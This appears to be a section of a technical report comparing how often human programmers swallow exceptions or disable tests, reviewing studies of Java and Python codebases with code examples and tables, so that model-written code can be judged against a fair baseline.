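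The choice of unit also affects confidence intervals, because handlers in the same file tend to be alike. Kery and colleagues measured the similarity of pairs of handlers, with identical code scoring 100%. Two handlers from unrelated projects scored 7% on average, two from the same project 18%, and two from the same file 65%. Programmers copy handlers, or they meet the same situation several times in one file and treat it the same way, so twenty empty handlers in one file may reflect a single decision. A confidence interval that treats every handler as independent will be too narrow, for people and probably for models too. Using the file or project as the sampling unit avoids most of this error.

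### Python: counts without a denominator

Many readers of model-written code care most about Python, but it has the weakest data of the three languages. For *Exception Miner* (2024), Souza, Alves and colleagues built a tool that searches for exception-handling anti-patterns in Java, TypeScript and Python. They ran it on 11 open-source projects that mix at least two of these languages and found 4,859 anti-patterns in the Java code, 1,151 in the TypeScript and 924 in the Python. They conclude that the anti-patterns occur up to four times more often in Java.

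The counts do not show that programmers are less careful in Java than in Python, because Souza and colleagues did not divide them by the number of handlers or lines of code. A project with a lot of Java and a little Python will show more Java anti-patterns even if its programmers are equally careful in both. In Airbyte, which moves data between systems, the tool found 1,658 anti-patterns in Java and 760 in Python, a ratio of about 2. In the Arduino project it found 1,133 and 24, a ratio of 47. Differences in the amount of code in each language probably account for much of the gap between these ratios.

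The tool also looks for a different set of patterns in each language, with ten in Java, nine in Python and five in TypeScript. Some of them have nothing to do with hiding errors. For example, a misplaced `raise` statement counts towards the Python total.

For Java, they also count five patterns separately. Swallowing was the most frequent, with 2,286 cases, or 47% of all the Java anti-patterns. Their definition of swallowing includes handlers that log too little as well as empty ones. They published the Python breakdown only on an accompanying website, so the paper has no count of swallowed errors in Python. Of the 924 Python anti-patterns, 760 come from Airbyte and the other 164 from five projects.

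None of the studies described so far gives a Python rate per handler. The Java rates are a poor substitute because Python has no checked exceptions. C# has none either, so its rates are a slightly better guess, but Python programmers use exceptions for ordinary control flow far more than the advice for C# would allow. A judge with a Python project is better off measuring that project's rate directly. Ruff's S110 rule finds the handlers that contain only `pass`, and a search for lines beginning with `except` gives an approximate denominator. Running both on the last version that people wrote without a model's help gives a human rate for the same language, team and kind of work. Like every count in this section, it will miss silent fallbacks, and it will be noisy in a project with only a few dozen handlers.

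The 2007, 2016 and 2017 studies counted only code older than today's coding models, so people wrote it. Souza and colleagues chose projects that were active in 2024, so models may have written some of that code.

### Popular projects and finished code

Researchers favor popular projects because they are public, substantial and rarely abandoned experiments. De Pádua and Shang started with GitHub projects that had several contributors and more than ten stars (bookmarks from other users), sorted them by number of stars, and picked a varied set. Souza and colleagues required at least 1,000 stars. Kery and colleagues included everything, even what they describe as student homework.

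Eight of de Pádua and Shang's nine Java projects have rates below the GitHub-wide 12.4%, as one would expect of popular projects, and five have less than half that rate. The exception, JDT Core, is among the most professional of the nine. The comparison is rough, because the two teams may have treated comments and test code differently.

Asaduzzaman and colleagues found no sign that experience helps developers avoid bad exception handling. They sorted developers into five levels by the number of changes they had submitted, and the experts had the highest frequencies for most of the bad practices. But people who submit more changes also write more handlers, and if the chart compares totals, that alone could explain the experts' higher frequencies.

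The right human sample for comparison depends on the work the model is doing. When an agent submits pull requests to a well-run project, the right standard is that project's own exception handlers, and comparing the agent with the 12.4% would make it look too good. When a model writes a small program for someone who would otherwise have written it alone, the GitHub-wide rate is closer to what that person would have produced.

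Popular projects are also older than model output. The handlers counted in a release are those left after years of maintenance, whereas a model's handlers are usually counted on the day it writes them. In *Trends on empty exception handlers for Java open source libraries*, Nogueira, Ribeiro and Zenha-Rela (2017) followed empty handlers through successive releases of several Java programs. In most of the programs, the percentage of empty handlers was lower in the last release than in the first.

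Counting only finished code could mislead. In a made-up example, a team writes 1,000 handlers, leaves 120 of them empty, and repairs 60 of those over the next five years. A researcher who then counts the finished code finds that 6% of the handlers are empty. A model that leaves 12% empty would seem to swallow errors twice as often as people, although the people also left 12% empty when their code was new.

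The decline may be partly cosmetic. Nogueira and colleagues observed that programmers often just added a comment to an empty handler, which still does nothing. This lowers the measured rate only if the researcher doesn't count commented handlers as empty. The percentage can also fall without any repairs if programmers keep adding better handlers and leave the old ones unchanged.

Counting by commit, a saved set of changes, avoids the problem of age. A researcher records how many of the commits people made in some period added a swallowed error, then does the same for a model's commits. This measures how often each introduces the defect, which is what the verdicts "shared" and "amplified" are about. But a rate per commit depends heavily on commit size. An agent that submits one change of 2,000 lines has many more chances per commit to add an empty handler than a person who submits twenty changes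 of 100 lines, so the researcher also has to calculate swallowed errors as a share of new handlers.

Ebert, Castor and Serebrenik (2015) found that developers often use empty catch blocks in bug fixes, including fixes for faults in exception handling. A sample of human commits that are mostly new features could therefore have a different rate of swallowed errors from a sample that is mostly bug fixes. Coding agents spend much of their time on bug reports, so the fair comparison for that work is people's bug fixes in the same language and preferably in the same project.

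## Why people swallow errors and what it costs

People who hide an error usually have a reason, even if a poor one. A language model may write the same handler where that reason doesn't apply, so a reviewer needs to know the usual reasons and check whether any applies.

### Reasons for ignoring an error

Programmers explain some swallowed errors in code comments and others in replies to bug reports. Yuan, Luo and colleagues collected both kinds of explanation in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014). They reported 171 suspicious error handlers to the developers of widely used server software, most of which stores or processes data across many computers. The developers fixed or confirmed 143 and rejected 17. One developer wrote, "I fail to see the reason to handle every exception."

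For that developer, some errors don't deserve any code. Other programmers believe that the error can't happen. A handler in HBase, a database, looked essentially like this:

```java
try {
    range = new TimeRange(timestamp, timestamp + 1);
} catch (IOException e) {
    // Will never happen
}
```

`TimeRange` throws an `IOException` if a range ends before it starts. Although this seems impossible when the end is the start plus one, it happens when the start is the largest value a Java whole number can hold, because adding 1 gives the most negative number. The handler then hides the exception. Yuan and colleagues say that this could have lost data, and the developers later fixed it.

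Many other empty handlers contained similar comments. A programmer who is sure that an exception is impossible can write `throw new AssertionError(e)` in the handler instead. The line never runs if the programmer is right, and it exposes the mistake otherwise.

Some programmers swallow an exception because they don't know what it means. A comment in an empty handler in CloudStack, which manages cloud servers, reads "Why this can happen? Ask God not me." Poor documentation is part of the cause. De Pádua and Shang, in *Studying the Relationship between Exception Handling Practices and Post-release Defects* (2018), cite a finding by Kechagia and Spinellis that 69% of methods had undocumented exceptions.

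Java's catch-or-declare rule gives programmers another reason to swallow errors. Yuan and colleagues ran their checker, Aspirator, on its own source code and found five empty handlers, all written only to satisfy the compiler. C# lacks the rule, and De Pádua and Shang say a dummy handler there may be a deliberate choice.

Editors make it easier to swallow errors. When a line of Java might raise a checked exception that nothing handles, Eclipse offers to wrap the line in a try block. By default, the generated handler contains a TODO comment and a call that prints the stack trace. The code then compiles, and the programmer has to remember to come back to it. About a tenth of the handlers that Kery and colleagues counted on GitHub only printed the stack trace. Some of those are probably generated stubs that nobody revisited, but the count doesn't distinguish them from handlers that somebody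 typed.

Inexperience may be another cause. Shah, Görg and Harrold interviewed developers about exception handling for papers in 2008 and 2010. *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (Lima, Rocha and colleagues, 2021) cites the 2010 paper for the claim that developers, mostly novices, neglect exception handling. Asaduzzaman and colleagues found high frequencies of bad practices among experts, but this need not contradict the claim, since those frequencies may be totals rather than shares.

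This evidence doesn't show how common each motive is. Only some programmers explain in a comment why they swallowed an error, and Yuan and colleagues partly guess at the reasons in other cases, including pressure from release deadlines.

Some of the reasons people swallow errors, such as poor documentation and Java's catch-or-declare rule, apply equally to code from a model, though Python has no such rule. A comment such as "will never happen" in model-written code is also weak evidence that the error can't occur, since the HBase programmers knew their own system and were still wrong.

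### Why testing seldom finds them

A programmer can test for a swallowed error with a few lines. This test gives the bank's `read_limit` function a damaged file, containing a 5 and a letter O, and expects an exception:

```python
def test_damaged_limit(tmp_path):
    path = tmp_path / "limit.txt"
    path.write_text("5O")
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        read_limit(path)
```

The version that handles errors properly passes the test, while the one that swallows them fails because it returns 500 and raises nothing. But programmers seldom write tests like this. Lima and colleagues cite a survey by Ebert and colleagues in which about 70% of companies did not test exception handling and had no specific technique for doing so.

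Lima and colleagues measured the gap in test coverage between error handling and other code in 27 Java libraries, 21 of them from the Apache Commons collection and all at least 11 years old. A coverage tool records which instructions run during the tests but doesn't separate error handling from other code, so they built a tool that matches the coverage report with the position of each try and catch block in the source. The medians below for catch blocks, try blocks and throw statements come from their per-library figures.

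| Part of the code | Median share of instructions that tests ran |
|---|---|
| All code | 82% |
| Inside try blocks | 83% |
| Inside catch blocks | 45% |
| Throw statements | 43% |

Tests entered an even smaller share of catch blocks, with a median of 30%. In Commons DBCP, a library that manages database connections and has 846 catch blocks, tests ran 92% of the instructions inside try blocks and 3% of those inside catch blocks. An overall coverage figure would hide this because catch blocks make up a small part of most programs.

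These are mature libraries, which Lima and colleagues chose partly for their good reputation, so less careful projects may well do worse. Handlers are also harder to test than other code, because a test has to cause a network connection or database to fail on demand. Tests that depend on something outside the program may also become flaky.

The libraries did better on a different measure. Lima and colleagues introduced 12,331 artificial faults into the exception-handling code, one at a time, and the existing tests detected 68% of them. The faults included deleting a handler, deleting a throw statement, and adding a handler that concealed every exception. This result doesn't show that the tests exercise the handlers well, because a test can detect a missing throw statement without entering a handler. The tests can't detect a fault inside a handler that none of them enters.

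*Exceptional Behaviors* recorded 17.9 million calls while the test suites of 25 Python systems ran. Of the 5,372 methods that ran, 21.4% raised an exception at least once. The other 78.6% is not a measure of missing tests, because some of those methods may have no way of raising one. A more telling result is that tests seldom trigger the exceptions that methods do raise. In the median method that raised any, one call in ten did so, and in a quarter of these methods at most one call in a hundred did. A method in Python's email library received 9,188 calls and raised its exception once, when a test passed it an empty string.

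These figures count exceptions raised rather than handlers entered, so they aren't directly comparable with the Java percentages. A test can also run a handler without checking its result. In Requests, a library for web connections, one function tries to read text as an internet address, catches the exception if it can't, and returns `False`. Fifteen of its 52 calls during testing raised the exception, but only two of those calls came from the test for invalid addresses. The other thirteen came from tests of something else, which would not necessarily fail if the function returned the wrong answer.

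Programmers have long preferred to test what should work. *Exceptional Behaviors* cites a 1994 experiment by Teasley and colleagues that found this habit, which expertise only partly reduced. Swallowed errors are easy to miss because programmers tend not to test the failure beforehand and the program doesn't report it when it happens.

### The worst failures

Yuan and colleagues drew a random sample of 198 severe failures from the bug trackers of five distributed systems, which spread their work across many computers. Four of the systems are written in Java (Cassandra, HBase, HDFS and Hadoop MapReduce), and Redis is written in C. The researchers read the reports, logs and fixes to trace the failures back to the code, and reproduced 73 of them.

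They classed 48 of the failures as catastrophic, meaning that an outage, a hang or lost data kept all or most users from using the system normally. In 92% of these, the program detected a non-fatal error and then handled it wrongly. Among the other 150 failures, the share was 25%.

The 92% is often the figure that people remember, but most of it isn't swallowing. The catastrophic failures break down as follows:

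| Cause | Share of the 48 |
|---|---|
| The handler ignored the error, or only logged it | 25% |
| The handler caught too many exception types and shut the system down | 8% |
| The handler contained a TODO or FIXME comment | 2% |
| Other wrong handling that running the handler once would have exposed | 23% |
| Complex mistakes in handling | 34% |
| Not caused by wrong handling | 8% |

The first three rows, which Yuan and colleagues call trivial mistakes, make up 35%. In the second row, the program overreacts to an error, which is nearly the opposite of swallowing it. In one HDFS failure, a handler was meant to shut down a storage server only if the server ran the wrong software version. But the handler caught `Throwable`, Java's widest exception type, so a temporary fault in the central server shut down every storage server in the cluster.

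Swallowed errors account for 12 of the 48 catastrophic failures, or about a quarter. In 11 of the 12, the program had logged the error. In one HBase failure, the program was splitting a large table in two. The split failed after the program had removed the old table's entry from its index, and the handler wrote "split failed" to the log and carried on. The data was lost, and the fix was to try the split again. A count of empty handlers would have missed nearly all of these cases, so it makes sense to count handlers that only log too, even though they seem milder. The median reproduced failure printed 824 log messages, so few people would have spotted the one that mattered in time.

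These findings may not fully apply to ordinary software. The systems studied are built to keep running when individual computers fail, so a single fault usually becomes a catastrophe only if the recovery code is also wrong. A program without such protection can fail badly in many simpler ways. HBase alone also accounted for 21 of the 48 catastrophic failures. Still, Yuan and colleagues cite an older study of IBM's MVS operating system in which faulty error recovery caused 21% of all failures and 36% of those with high impact.

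### Rare handlers with large effects

To see how many such handlers remained, Yuan and colleagues wrote Aspirator, a checker with rules for the three trivial mistakes. It reads compiled Java code and reports handlers that are empty or only log, contain a TODO or FIXME, or catch too many exception types and shut the program down. It tries to skip harmless cases, such as an empty handler followed immediately by code that checks whether the work succeeded. The team also set it to ignore missing files and errors during shutdown.

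Aspirator examined 36,745 handlers in nine systems. The team classed 121 of its warnings as bugs, 379 as bad practices whose effects they couldn't determine, and 115 as false alarms. Developers fixed or confirmed 143 of the handlers, of which 85 were bugs and 58 were bad practices. Most of the nine systems already used other checking tools on every change.

The 500 bugs and bad practices come to 1.4% of the handlers. That seems to conflict with the human rates for Java, where roughly a fifth of handlers in popular projects are empty or only log. Aspirator's exclusions probably explain much of the difference. Aspirator gave 60 warnings for the Tomcat web server, where Monperrus and colleagues had counted 309 empty handlers in what may be another version. Because the 1.4% covers only handlers that still looked suspicious after filtering, it would be the wrong human rate to compare with a model's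 raw count.

A second apparent conflict is that some of the patterns Yuan and colleagues blame for catastrophes are very rare in the code. Only 18 of the 36,745 handlers, about one in 2,000, caught too broad a range of errors and shut the system down, yet that mistake caused 8% of the catastrophic failures. Both figures can be right because the first is a share of all handlers and the second is a share of catastrophic failures. A rare mistake can cause many of those failures if it can stop every computer in a cluster.

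The repair is correspondingly easy. Yuan and colleagues estimate that fixing the bugs that Aspirator catches would have prevented 33% of the catastrophic failures in the four Java systems. A low rate of swallowed errors therefore isn't enough for a judge to conclude that a model handles errors well. Twenty ignored failures to delete a temporary file may matter less than one ignored failure to save a payment, so the judge should also consider what each handler protects.

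However, a system's rate of handler bugs doesn't reliably predict how many catastrophic failures it will have. Cassandra had the fewest bugs per handler among the nine systems and the fewest catastrophic failures among the five, 2 in a sample of 40. But Hadoop's YARN and MapReduce had the most bugs per handler, 13 in 1,069, while HBase had far fewer bugs per handler and far more catastrophic failures than MapReduce.

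### Ordinary bugs

De Pádua and Shang (2018) tested whether files with more bad handlers also have more bugs after release. They studied Hadoop, the Java database library Hibernate, and Umbraco, a C# system for managing websites. For each project, they fitted a statistical model of the chance that a file would need a bug fix after a particular release. They started with known predictors of bugs, such as a file's size, its complexity, how often people had changed it and how many bugs it had before release, and then added measures of 17 anti-patterns.

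Most of the 17 had no statistically significant link to later bugs. Four did, in at least one project:

| Pattern | Project | Change in predicted chance of a bug when the measure rises 10% above its mean |
|---|---|---|
| Generic catch (with the number and size of handlers) | Umbraco | +10.5% |
| Dummy handler | Umbraco | +2.9% |
| Dummy handler | Hibernate | +0.8% |
| Ignoring an interrupted thread | Hadoop | +1.4% |
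| Logging an error and raising it again | Hadoop | +0.3% |

The largest effect, 10.5%, is the least clear. Generic catches rose and fell so closely with the number and size of handlers that the model combined them into one measure, so the figure applies to the whole group. The evidence of harm is strongest for dummy handlers, since they appear in two projects written in different languages. In Hibernate, files whose handlers more often wrapped an exception in a clearer one and re-raised it had a lower chance of later bugs, which fits the usual advice.

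Empty handlers are missing from the table, but that is weak evidence that they are harmless. The statistical method drops measures that overlap with others, and Umbraco had only 93 files with bugs after release. The method also relies on somebody noticing and reporting a bug, which a swallowed error makes less likely. De Pádua and Shang make no causal claim either way. Files that access databases or networks may simply have more dummy handlers and also do more difficult work.

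*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether coding agents can find the bugs that maintainers care about. It collects bugs that were already present in 20 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects on 1 January 2025 and that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Of the 2,444 bugs that the researchers sorted into types, 41 (1.7%) were "swallowed or mislabelled" errors.

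That figure depends heavily on language models, which identified the bug fixes, described each bug, checked that it was present at the start, proposed the list of types and assigned a type to each bug. Paina and colleagues checked 100 of the bugs by hand and rejected 12. A model reviewed the whole set and rejected 8.5%, but the two reviews mostly disagreed about which bugs to reject, so the team kept all the bugs. A share as small as 1.7% could change noticeably if models misjudged even a few dozen cases.

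The category is also broader than swallowing, since it includes errors with a misleading type or message and errors that the code creates but never raises. But each bug gets only one type, so a swallowed error that led to some other fault may be in another category. The set is human only in that maintainers chose what to fix, and by 2025 a model may already have written some of the code.

With those reservations, 1.7% is a plausible human figure for everyday maintenance in these languages. It doesn't contradict the 25% from Yuan and colleagues, which covers only the worst failures of systems designed to survive errors, while PROBE's figure covers whatever maintainers fixed, down to minor faults. The 1.7% doesn't measure how often people swallow errors, because most swallowed errors never lead to a bug fix.

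PROBE also gives 2.6% for coding agents, but that is the share of swallowed or mislabelled errors among the bugs they reported when searching existing code in the same 20 projects. It doesn't measure the share among bugs that agents write, so it can't be used to compare agents with human programmers.

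## Counting disabled tests and checking the deadline explanation

Disabling a test is another way to hide a failure. The bug remains, but the failure no longer appears in the team's test report. Human programmers regularly disable tests, and most of those tests never run again.

The main evidence comes from *How Disabled Tests Manifest in Test Maintainability Challenges?* by Kim, Yang and colleagues (2021), who followed 15 open-source Java systems from January 2015 to January 2020. They started with the 1,000 most popular Java projects on GitHub and kept the active ones in the top tenth for size, stars and number of commits. The 15 include Hadoop, HBase and Cassandra, whose failures Yuan and colleagues had studied, as well as the message broker Kafka and the chat server Openfire.

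### Four ways to disable a Java test

In JUnit and TestNG, two widely used Java testing tools, the annotation `@Test` marks a method as a test. Kim and colleagues counted four edits that stop such a test from running, shown here on the bank's minimum fee:

```java
// Ignore it (JUnit)
@Ignore
@Test
public void minimumFee() { assertEquals(1, fee(10)); }

// Switch it off with a setting (TestNG)
@Test(enabled = false)
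public void minimumFee() { assertEquals(1, fee(10)); }

// Delete the annotation
public void minimumFee() { assertEquals(1, fee(10)); }

// Comment out the whole test
// @Test
// public void minimumFee() { assertEquals(1, fee(10)); }
```

Deleting the annotation is the hardest edit to detect, because the remaining method looks like one of the many ordinary helper methods in test files. Kim and colleagues' tool therefore counted a method without `@Test` as disabled only if the same method had the annotation in an earlier or later version. To find commented-out tests, it searched comments for `@Test` followed by a valid method heading and a closing bracket. It then matched every test with its counterpart in the next commit to avoid counting renamed or moved tests as deleted.

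Kim and colleagues checked 584 of the detected changes by hand and found that 97% were correctly identified. The figure was 98% for disabling a test, 96% for re-enabling one and 92% for deleting a disabled one. Some errors arose when a project moved its annotations from one testing tool to another.

They could not measure how many disabled tests the tool missed. It doesn't recognise tests in the old JUnit 3 style, which has no annotations, and it ignores tests with only their assertions commented out. The four edits also don't include `@Disabled`, which replaced `@Ignore` in JUnit 5. The count is therefore more likely too low than too high.

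### About one commit in 130

The tool found 3,111 disabling changes in 949 commits. Of these, 2,581 switched off a single test method and 530 switched off a whole class of tests. The 15 systems had 122,140 commits in the period, so 0.78 of every 100 commits disabled at least one test. The rate of disabling changes was higher, at 2.5 per 100 commits, because those 949 commits made 3.3 such changes each on average. Even this rate understates how many tests stopped running, since disabling a class counts as one change however many tests the class contains.

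Kim and colleagues report that changes disabling tests were 19% more common than ordinary refactoring of test code, meaning renaming tests and changing parameter types (3,111 changes against 2,615). However, fewer commits disabled tests (949) than refactored them (1,334). Both counts are correct, but calling disabling "more common than renaming" makes it sound more routine than it was, since one commit in 130 disabled tests.

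To compare a coding agent with this human rate, a judge needs to know what the 122,140 commits include. Many of them probably touch no tests, and commit size matters here as it does for empty handlers. Kim and colleagues also don't break the 949 commits down by project. A few projects may account for most of them, as JDT Core did for empty handlers in Java, so the project's own history is again the better baseline.

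### Most disabled tests never come back

Kim and colleagues traced 3,017 disabled tests to the end of the period. By then, 1,251 (41%) were still disabled, 918 (30%) were running again and developers had deleted the other 848 (28%). The paper's summary gives the 41% figure, but deleted tests don't check anything either, so 70% of the tests were no longer checking anything. Some of the deletions were surely right, because the feature those tests covered no longer existed.

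Some of the 1,251 tests may have been re-enabled after January 2020, when the study ended. Probably few were, because they had already been disabled for a median of 793 days. Twenty-one of them had been re-enabled once and then disabled again, in some cases because the test failed again or an outside package changed version.

The median time was 39 days to re-enable a test and 92 days to delete one. These seem to be medians of averages, perhaps one average for each project. The shortest re-enabling time listed is 8.4 days, but Kim and colleagues describe tests that developers disabled by accident and restored immediately, so the minimum would be shorter if each test counted separately. The 39-day figure also covers only the 30% of disabled tests that developers re-enabled, so it is a poor guide for a newly disabled test, which will most likely never run again.

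When developers re-enabled tests, they left the test itself unchanged in 582 of 1,011 changes (58%). This suggests that the test had often been correct and that the fault was in the program or in something the test depended on.

### What the developers were doing

To find out why people disable tests, two of the researchers read a random sample of 349 cases, along with commit messages, comments near the test, bug reports and related commits. They sorted the cases separately before comparing results, and their agreement was good (a Cohen's kappa of 0.7, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). After they removed false detections, the categories in their table add up to 327 tests.

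| Reason | Tests | Share | How many came back, where reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding a test failure | 133 | 41% | 31% after the bug fix |
| Precaution during feature work | 78 | 24% | 30 of the 62 linked to new or improved features |
| Leaving the test for people to run by hand | 38 | 12% | |
| Trouble with outside software | 21 | 6% | 6 of 21 |
| Problems in the design of the tests | 16 | 5% | |
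| Obsolete, accidental or unexplained | 41 | 13% | 7 of 32 unexplained, all 4 accidental |

In 81 of the 133 cases where developers hid a failure, a bug was waiting for a fix. Disabling the test can be sensible then, since a bug may take weeks to repair and a test that fails all that time makes it harder for everyone else to see new failures. Another 42 tests were flaky. In 7 cases the developers had decided not to fix the problem, 2 tests were too slow, and 1 failed because of an incompatible library.

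Kim and colleagues say that developers re-enabled 31% of the tests in this group after the bug fix, but elsewhere they give 32 of 131, which is 24%. Even at the higher figure, developers did not re-enable about two thirds of the tests that had caught a problem, or seemed to. Those tests would have shown whether the fix worked and caught the same bug if it came back.

The clearest evidence that developers forgot about disabled tests comes from the 141 sampled tests that were still disabled at the end. Only 10% were waiting on an open issue. For 68%, the team had already fixed the issue, and the other 22% had no record in the project's issue tracker. In Hive, a data warehouse, several tests stayed disabled after the bug reports that explained them were closed.

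Half of the precautionary cases also stayed disabled. In Flink, which processes streams of data, developers commented out tests for retrieving log files because a new web interface couldn't do that yet, and left a TODO note to bring the tests back. This is reasonable, but it relies on somebody rereading the note.

Some of the other reasons would satisfy most reviewers. Of the 38 tests left for people to run by hand, 24 needed something an automated build may not have, such as a secret key or a configured database, and 13 took a lot of time or computing resources. Flink's developers, for example, wrote that they should run certain speed tests by hand before each release. Kim and colleagues could not tell whether anybody remembered to run the manual tests. Fourteen tests didn't suit the class that inherited them, so disabling them lost little.

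There is a well-documented human precedent for a reviewer to consider when a model has switched off a failing test. Kim and colleagues studied tests that were turned off altogether and did not look for tests that still run but check nothing.

### Flaky tests as a reason

About one in eight of the sampled tests was disabled because it was flaky, and developers later re-enabled only 7 of those 42. Disabling such tests is attractive because random failures waste time and lead people to ignore failures. In Eck, Palomba and colleagues' *Understanding Flaky Tests* (2019), a survey of 121 developers, 88 said that a flaky test is no longer fully reliable, which may lead people to overlook a real failure.

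Disabling a flaky test is risky when the program causes the flakiness. Eck and colleagues asked 21 developers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, to classify 200 flaky tests they had fixed. In 34% of the cases where threads interfered with one another, the fault was in the program. Across all 234 causes (a test could have more than one), the share works out at about 10%. Users could run into such a fault too, and after somebody disables the test, the remaining tests may not reveal it.

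The Mozilla developers disabled the test for only about 13 of the 234 causes. Far more often they made the test wait for an event, repaired an assertion or removed a dependency between tests. Eck and colleagues chose only flaky tests that Mozilla had recorded as fixed, which would leave out any that developers disabled without calling it a fix, so the figure isn't evidence that Mozilla is unusually careful.

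### Skip and xfail in Python

Kim and colleagues counted only Java. Python programmers who use pytest have two markers for tests that cannot pass, and the markers do different things. According to pytest's *How to use skip and xfail to deal with tests*, a skipped test does not run, whereas a test marked `xfail` runs and pytest expects it to fail. Neither outcome breaks the build. Here are both on the bank's code:

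```python
@pytest.mark.skipif(sys.platform == "win32",
                    reason="uses Unix file permissions")
def test_limit_file_is_private():
    ...

@pytest.mark.xfail(strict=True, raises=AssertionError,
                   reason="minimum fee not built yet")
def test_minimum_fee():
    assert fee(10) == 1
```

The skip applies only on Windows, where the test makes no sense. The `xfail` covers a feature that nobody has written yet. When a programmer adds the minimum fee, the test passes, and `strict=True` makes pytest report the unexpected pass as a failure. The programmer then has to remove the marker, and the bank has a working test for the new feature. Most of the Java developers in Kim and colleagues' sample had no such reminder.

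Without `strict`, the build succeeds whether an `xfail` test passes or fails, so few people would notice if the feature started working. In *How and why I use pytest's xfail*, Ganssle calls non-strict `xfail` close to a skip that uses more computing time. His rule is to use `xfail` for tests that should pass but currently don't, and to skip only under a condition. He calls a test that never runs and that nobody intends to make pass "just dead code". He allows an exception for a flaky test whose exact conditions would take too long to work out, if a comment explains the skip.

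Even a strict `xfail` shows only that the test failed, possibly for the wrong reason. Ganssle gives an example where a misspelt variable name caused the failure. Naming the expected exception with `raises`, as in the bank's test, rules out some of these mistakes. A reviewer should also look for `run=False` in the marker, which prevents the test from running, and for a call to `pytest.xfail()` inside the test, which stops it at that line. Both are much like skipping the test.

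The most familiar legitimate reason to skip a test is that it is meant for only one operating system. Job and Hora, in *How and Why Developers Implement OS-Specific Tests*, examined 100 popular Python projects and found tests that check the operating system in 56 of them. About 65% of the checks were in markers such as `skipif`, and the rest were in the test code. The most common reasons for the checks were an external resource unavailable on some system (30%) and a part of Python's standard library that didn't support the system (18%).

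But 14% of these tests checked the operating system because the test was flaky. So a skip with a precise condition and a clear reason can still be a way around an unreliable test, and Job and Hora note that developers may add one instead of fixing the cause. Their percentages cover only tests that check the operating system, so they don't show how often Python programmers skip tests for other reasons or for no reason.

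*Unit testing, model validation, and biological simulation* (Sarma, Jacobs and colleagues, 2015) describes how OpenWorm, a project building a computer simulation of a roundworm, uses skipped tests and expected failures for features and data that aren't ready. In projects that use pytest, the option `-rxXs` lists skipped tests, expected failures and unexpected passes with their reasons, which makes it a quick check on a change from a person or a model.

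### Do deadlines drive it?

Kim and colleagues suggest a common explanation for disabled tests, that developers may switch off hard-to-fix ones to deliver a project on time. But none of the categories in their manual sample refers to a deadline.

That absence is only weak evidence against the deadline explanation. The categories record what was wrong with the test, such as a bug or a missing feature, not why the developer disabled it instead of dealing with the problem that day, so a deadline could be the reason in any category. A programmer who disables a test the night before a release is also more likely to write "disable flaky test" in the commit message than "we are late". The researchers found no explanation for 32 of the tests.

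Eck and colleagues similarly think that Mozilla's developers probably lacked time when they disabled 16% of the flaky tests whose assertions allowed too narrow a range of values. But the developers rated those tests among the easiest to fix. They rated tests in which threads interfered with one another among the hardest, and disabled only 1% of them. One would expect the opposite if people gave up on the repairs they had no time for. The ratings may be misleading, though, since a developer who simply disables a test will naturally rate the work as easy.

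#### Austin's model of shortcuts

The best-known theory of how deadlines lead to shortcuts is a mathematical model by Robert Austin, then at Harvard Business School, in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (2001). He defines a shortcut as a private decision that keeps a developer on schedule but harms the project. *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, gives his example of a team that was late with the software for a new factory and chose a shortcut they knew would eventually crash the system. It crashed a few months later, and the shutdown cost more than a delay would have.

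In the model, two developers work for one manager. Each has a deadline, which is unrealistic with probability *p*, and neither knows whether the other's deadline is realistic. A developer with a realistic deadline delivers good work on time and has nothing to decide. One with an unrealistic deadline either reports the delay or takes a shortcut that the manager cannot detect. There are three costs:

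- *C* is the damage to a developer's career from being late when the colleague is on time.
- *Q₁* is the cost to each developer, through the company's reputation, if one of them takes a shortcut.
- *Q₂* is the cost to each if both do. It is larger than *Q₁* but smaller than *C*.

Suppose Ana has an unrealistic deadline and her colleague Ben always reports delays honestly. If Ana is honest too, she looks bad only when Ben's deadline happens to be realistic, which has probability 1 − *p*. Her expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. If she takes a shortcut, she pays *Q₁* for certain. Honesty is cheaper when

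(1 − *p*) × *C* < *Q₁*, or *p* > 1 − *Q₁* / *C*

With *C* = 4 and *Q₁* = 2, the threshold is 0.5. If 40% of deadlines are unrealistic, Ana loses 2.4 by being honest and 2 by taking a shortcut, so she takes the shortcut. If 60% are unrealistic, she loses only 1.6 by being honest, because being late carries less stigma when Ben is probably late as well, so she reports the delay.

If Ben takes shortcuts, he always appears to be on time, and Ana does better by taking them too, whatever the value of *p*. So above the threshold, the two could settle into both taking shortcuts or both being honest. Austin assumes that they choose honesty, because it leaves both of them better off. His model therefore predicts that as unrealistic deadlines become more frequent, shortcuts increase up to the threshold and then disappear. The resulting advice to managers is to set deadlines so tight that missing them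 is normal.

Austin's model is derived from assumptions and includes no observations of programmers. It also fits disabled tests imperfectly, because the manager in the model can't see a shortcut. A skip marker appears in the commit and the test report, where a reviewer can question it. The model better fits hidden shortcuts, such as a handler that swallows an error.

#### A test of the model with students

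Basten, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of time pressure on software quality*, ran what they describe as the first experiments on Austin's model. Students finishing a software development course at a German university earned more money if they incurred fewer of the model's penalties. In the first experiment, 48 students chose between reporting a delay and taking a shortcut. In the second, 124 students wrote small web pages in HTML. The costs gave a threshold of 0.5 in both experiments.

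The table shows how often they took shortcuts. The last column, calculated from the published counts, includes the rounds in which the deadline was realistic.

| Experiment | Chance of an unrealistic deadline | Shortcuts per 100 unrealistic deadlines | Shortcuts per 100 deadlines of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice only | 40% | 75 | 30 |
| Choice only | 60% | 42 | 25 |
| Choice only | 75% | 44 | 33 |
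| Choice only | 90% | 21 | 19 |
| Writing HTML | 40% | 58 | 26 |
| Writing HTML | 50% | 45 | 24 |
| Writing HTML | 70% | 37 | 27 |
| Writing HTML | 90% | 40 | 36 |

Shortcuts continued above the threshold in both experiments. Basten and colleagues conclude that a higher chance of unrealistic deadlines goes with higher quality, which is broadly true of the decisions students made under pressure. But in the HTML experiment, the total number of shortcuts was highest when 90% of deadlines were unrealistic, because students had many more occasions to take one. A manager who cares how much poor work reaches customers would look at that total.

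The statistics for the second experiment are also weak. A test across all the individual decisions found a significant difference, but each student made several, so the decisions were not independent. A test for a trend across the pairs of students found no significant trend.

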